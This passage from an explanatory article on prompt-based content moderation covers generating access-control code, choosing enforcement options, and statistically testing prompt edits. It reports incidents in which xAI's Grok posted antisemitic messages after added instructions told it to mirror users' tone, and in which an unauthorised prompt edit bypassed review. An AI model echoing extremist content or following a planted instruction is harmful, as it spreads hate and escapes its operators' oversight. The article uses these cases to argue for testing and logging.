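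Someone has to turn the written policy into code, and language models make mistakes when they do. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) compares a single prompt with a longer process on 372 written rules about who may do what with which records. In the longer process, a model first identifies the parts of each rule, such as the person, the action and any condition. Software checks those parts against a list of permitted terms, the model writes the code, and other software tests the code and returns errors for correction.

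The longer process produced code that passed every check for 50.3% of the rules, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of this gap arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 rules. For those 77, 74.0% of the single prompt's code passed every check, compared with 90.9% for the longer process. The longer process still rejected 166 rules as unclear, so a person would have to clarify or code almost half of all the rules.

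Generated code can get a rule wrong and still run normally. For example, a rule about "the assigned nurse" can become one that gives every nurse access. The automatic tests may miss such errors because the system builds them from the same reading of the rule as the code. So Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy don't claim that code that passes the tests always matches the original intent. A person should compare the code with the written policy, but only once per rule rather than for every decision.

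Code can only enforce conditions that a program can check. It can't identify insults, but it can limit what happens after the model classifies a post. The forum's software could require a moderator's approval for every ban, or pause removals if the number of flagged posts suddenly doubles after a prompt edit.

### When is each option worth its cost?

Prompting is cheap and quick, so it is a strong default. In *AxBench* (2025), it also did better than activation steering methods, which are more technical and change a model's internal activations as it runs. That test measured how well models could be made to bring particular concepts into their text, so it doesn't show that prompting is enough to enforce a policy.

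| Option | Main cost | When it is worth it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer policy text | Staff time | For almost any policy |
| Automatic rewriting | It may add rules that nobody chose | When staff will review the new text |
| Fast model trained to read policies | Running the model and revising policies at each upgrade | With many posts and frequent policy changes, or unusual definitions |
| Model that reasons about the policy | More time and computing power per post | For borderline posts, or when moderators need an explanation |
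| Filter trained on fixed rules | New data and training for each rule change | When there are many rules and they seldom change |
| Hierarchy training | Training, longer answers and some extra refusals | For a small model that often meets conflicting instructions |
| Rules in code | Writing and checking the code | For harmful or irreversible actions that a program can recognise |

An organisation that uses a commercial model through an online service usually can't do hierarchy training itself, but it can add a hint about priorities and check the model's actions in code.

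The forum's choice depends mostly on how unusual its rules are. A strong general-purpose model may apply an ordinary harassment policy about as well as a policy-trained one, though a small policy-trained model could be cheaper to run. The thread for friendly insults is a better reason to try a policy-trained model, because its rules permit language that general-purpose models tend to flag.

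## How should a change to a prompt stack be tested?

In April 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. The sentences limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality, so the company released the new prompt with the model on 16 April.

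While investigating complaints about Claude Code that began in March, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect, using a broader set of tests than before. One test linked two sentences to a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew them on 20 April. The company says the sentences did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing them alone might have missed the problem.

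A drop of that size is hard to detect. Jarmak cites an analysis of 60,000 runs of coding agents, in which the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the benchmark.

Two earlier changes had also caused complaints. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. The other was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. The bug changed the prompt stack by removing part of the model's earlier turns, even though nobody had edited a prompt. It got past code reviews and automated tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle.

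Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, had a more serious failure in July 2025, when a software update added eleven old instructions to its prompt. The bot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI disabled it after 16 hours. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff found the cause through ablations and other experiments. They blamed three lines, including an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post the bot was answering. This instruction led the bot to join in with extremist posts, though it does little harm when the post is friendly.

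xAI said it normally tests the whole bot before a release, including its system prompt. Those tests did not stop instructions that arrived through other software. In a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained, the company said it had changed neither the model's parameters nor its training data.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the company had also edited the bot's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

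### Checking the policy text first

Before the forum's staff test how an edit affects the model, they can test whether the new policy text is clear. Chakrabarti and colleagues developed a method for this, Binocular Labeling, while preparing the training data for CoPE:

1. A person writes the policy.
2. A language model rewrites it, changing the language as much as possible but keeping the meaning, length and format. A person then corrects any odd word choices.
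3. A moderation model labels the same posts under both versions.
4. People set aside the posts with matching labels and read only the rest. For each one, they decide which label follows the policy more faithfully.
5. They revise the policy to remove the ambiguities they found, and repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

Suppose a member writes "everyone in this thread is an idiot". The model flags the post under one version of the prompt and allows it under the other, because the policy doesn't specify whether insulting a group counts as insulting its members. The staff can settle this by adding one sentence to the policy.

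To calculate F1 between two sets of labels, the staff treat either set as the correct answers. When both versions flag the same number of posts, F1 is the share of each version's flagged posts that the other also flags. If each version flags 100 of 1,000 posts, an F1 of 0.9 means that both flag the same 90 posts and each flags ten others, so the wording still affects 20 decisions when the procedure stops.

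Both versions of the prompt can produce the same wrong label, because an error that comes from the model's default behaviour will usually appear under both. For example, if the policy allows friendly insults in one thread but the model flags them under both versions, the labels match, and staff who read only the posts where the labels differ will miss the error. They should therefore also read a random sample of the posts where the labels match.

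A mismatch may come from an unclear policy, a change in meaning, or run-to-run noise. The staff should do the final check on new posts, because each revision tends to fit the policy to the posts they have just read.

### A fixed set of cases

To compare one edit with the next, the forum needs a set of posts that stays the same. It might choose 1,000:

- 500 random recent posts
- 300 borderline posts
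- 100 posts for which the policy goes against the model's defaults, such as friendly insults in the thread that permits them
- 100 posts on which the model has made mistakes before, or where a mistake would be serious, such as threats

At least two moderators should independently label each post in the test set and record where they disagree. Palla and colleagues recommend building libraries of difficult real cases, including satire and references that only people in a particular region would understand. Staff should report results separately for the randomly chosen half of the test set, since the other half is deliberately difficult.

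Staff who read every failure and adjust the policy in response will gradually fit it to these particular posts. They can set aside 200 of the 1,000 posts and check the results on those 200 only when deciding whether to release an edit.

### Which tests to run

| Test | What changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | A few random flips, which set the noise floor |
| Paraphrase | The policy's wording | No more flips than in the repeat, at least on posts that moderators agree about |
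| Policy reversal | One rule | The listed cases flip and the others don't |
| Whole stack | The policy runs inside the live product instead of alone | The same decisions as in the separate test |
| New model version | The model | No flips beyond the noise floor that moderators consider wrong |

For a policy reversal, the staff list in advance the cases that should change. If they extend the policy to public figures, for example, the decision on the post about the mayor should change. They then remove the extension and check that the decision goes back to "allow".

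A stricter test reverses a rule the model probably follows by default. The staff could temporarily permit insults between members, without publishing the change. If the model still flags those insults, it is relying on its defaults. Policies that differ by a single deleted item, like some used to train CoPE, are also useful, because nothing else in the text could explain a new decision.

A whole-stack test should use the exact prompt that the live software assembles, since layers can interact and the software may add text that the policy team never sees. Staff can first compare the assembled text with the version they approved. This requires no calls to the model and would have exposed Grok's eleven extra lines. Anthropic found that two unrelated internal experiments had made its session bug harder to reproduce, and it now wants more of its staff to use the public build.

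A new model version requires a full rerun even if the prompt stays the same. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, and to restrict instructions written for one model to that model. Jarmak advises fixing the model version during a comparison, or recording the dates if the provider doesn't offer a fixed version. The forum could also run its cases every week without editing its prompts. If more decisions change than noise would explain, the cause is probably the model or a layer that the forum doesn't control.

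Tests before release will still miss some problems, as they did at both companies. Anthropic says it will release risky changes gradually and allow time for problems to appear. The forum could apply a new prompt to 5% of posts and have moderators check a sample of the decisions. It can't count on users to notice errors, because nobody sees most of its model's decisions. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Claude Code user making the same point about automated work, where a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

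### Counting flips in each direction

Suppose the staff run the old and new prompts on all 1,000 cases and get these results:

| | New prompt: flag | New prompt: allow |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt: flag | 280 | 20 |
| Old prompt: allow | 40 | 660 |

The edit changes 60 decisions, or 6% of the total, but the share of posts flagged rises only from 30% to 32%. Someone who sees only the totals might conclude that the edit affected 20 posts.

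McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of yes-or-no results on the same items, uses only those 60 flips. If the edit made the model neither stricter nor more lenient, flips in each direction should be about equally common. The test statistic measures how far they are from an even split:

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) ≈ 6.67

A value this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), so the new prompt has probably made the model stricter on posts like these. Treating the results as two separate samples of 1,000 posts would give a p-value of about 0.33 and miss the change. That calculation allows for the possibility that one sample contained more violations than the other, which can't happen when both prompts judge the same posts.

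The test detects only a net shift in decisions. If 30 decisions had changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero, even though the same number of members would have been affected. The staff therefore also need to compare the flip rate with the noise floor. Random flips tend to be balanced, so they don't create a false shift, but they can make a real one harder to detect.

A stricter model isn't necessarily more accurate. To test accuracy, moderators can decide which prompt was right about each of the 60 posts. If the new prompt was right about 35 and the old one about 25, the statistic is (35 − 25)² / 60 ≈ 1.67, with a p-value of about 0.2, which is weak evidence that the edit improved the model's decisions.

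Small test sets can miss real changes. With fewer than six flips, an exact version of the test can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if every flip is in the same direction. If an edit changes 6% of decisions, a test needs about 1,200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 2 percentage points, and about 4,700 for a shift of 1 point. Jarmak recommends deciding before the test what size of change would matter, and drawing no conclusion if the test is too small to detect it.

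Repeating the runs also prevents false conclusions. In one of Jarmak's tests, with five coding tasks, one configuration scored 0.054 higher than another after a single run of each. After three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035. Most of the original gap came from one task, on which the two configurations then scored the same every time. Jarmak considers three runs a workable minimum. The forum could take the majority decision from three runs for each post and apply McNemar's test to those decisions, but it shouldn't count the three runs as separate posts. Posts from the same argument aren't fully independent either, since their decisions may all flip for the same reason.

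### When no case fails

Some mistakes should almost never happen, such as allowing a threat of violence. Suppose the staff test 300 threats and the model flags them all. If its true miss rate is *r* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is:

P(no misses in 300 trials) = (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰

If the true miss rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no misses in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to nearly 1% at the 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit after *n* trials with no misses is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

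Running 30 threats ten times each shows how reliably the model handles those 30 but reveals little about others, so it is no substitute for testing 300 different threats. The limit also applies only to cases like the ones tested. If xAI had tested its bot's instructions on 300 friendly conversations, it might have found no failures and still had no warning of what the bot would write in reply to extremist posts.

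The same limit applies to the matching labels in Binocular Labeling. If the staff read 300 of them at random and find no errors, up to about 1% of the matching labels could still be wrong. If a forum screens 10,000 posts a day, nearly 100 of those decisions could be wrong.

### A log of every edit

Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt's structure, formatting or phrasing and the reason for it, similar to version control for code. They also suggest logging the inputs, the parts of the policy included in the prompt and the resulting outputs, so that auditors can examine how decisions changed after an edit. The log can also supply cases for later tests.

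Documenting every small edit takes time, but leaving edits undocumented makes changes in enforcement hard to trace. Software can remove most of this trade-off by automatically saving each version and its differences from the last one, so that a person only has to write a sentence explaining the reason for the change.

A log that people update by hand can be wrong. In the early morning of 14 May 2025, someone changed the Grok bot's prompt to direct it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI called the edit unauthorised and promised to publish its prompts, according to a statement that VentureBeat reproduces. The edit bypassed the existing review, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. Two months later, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for a failure in July did not appear in the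 history of its published prompts. He recommended updating the public record automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

The forum's software should therefore save the full text it sends to the model and block any version of the policy that isn't in the log. Each log entry could also include the author, the model version and the test results. If the software stores the version number with every decision, the staff can rerun a member's post under the same text when she appeals. The staff still can't log hidden instructions from the platform, which is another reason to run the fixed cases every week.

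People can also use a log to settle disputes about which prompt is in use. InfoQ reports one user's claim that the length limits were still in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic's announcement. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim without a reliable public record.

### What testing costs

Testing the old and new prompts three times each on 1,000 cases takes 6,000 calls to the model. Running ten paraphrases once on each case adds 10,000. The total of 16,000 is about as many calls as the forum makes in a day and a half of normal moderation, so the computing cost is modest unless the staff edit the policy very often. Tests of agents cost much more because one task may involve dozens of calls.

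Staff time may be the larger cost. If two moderators each spend half a minute on every post, labelling 1,000 posts takes about 17 hours, though most of the labels will remain valid after each edit. Reading 60 flips takes about an hour at a minute each. Chakrabarti and colleagues say Binocular Labeling is still quite time-consuming, even though people don't have to label most posts by hand.

Running every test after every edit would remove much of the speed that makes prompting attractive. An edit's length is a poor guide to how much testing it needs, since Anthropic's problem came from two sentences. After every edit, the forum could instead check the assembled text and run the fixed cases once, which takes 1,000 calls. It would run the remaining tests only if the number of flips exceeded the noise floor or the edit changed a rule.

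Sometimes the staff will need a new rule within minutes, for example during a wave of coordinated abuse. They can release it immediately and have moderators confirm each removal until the tests are finished.
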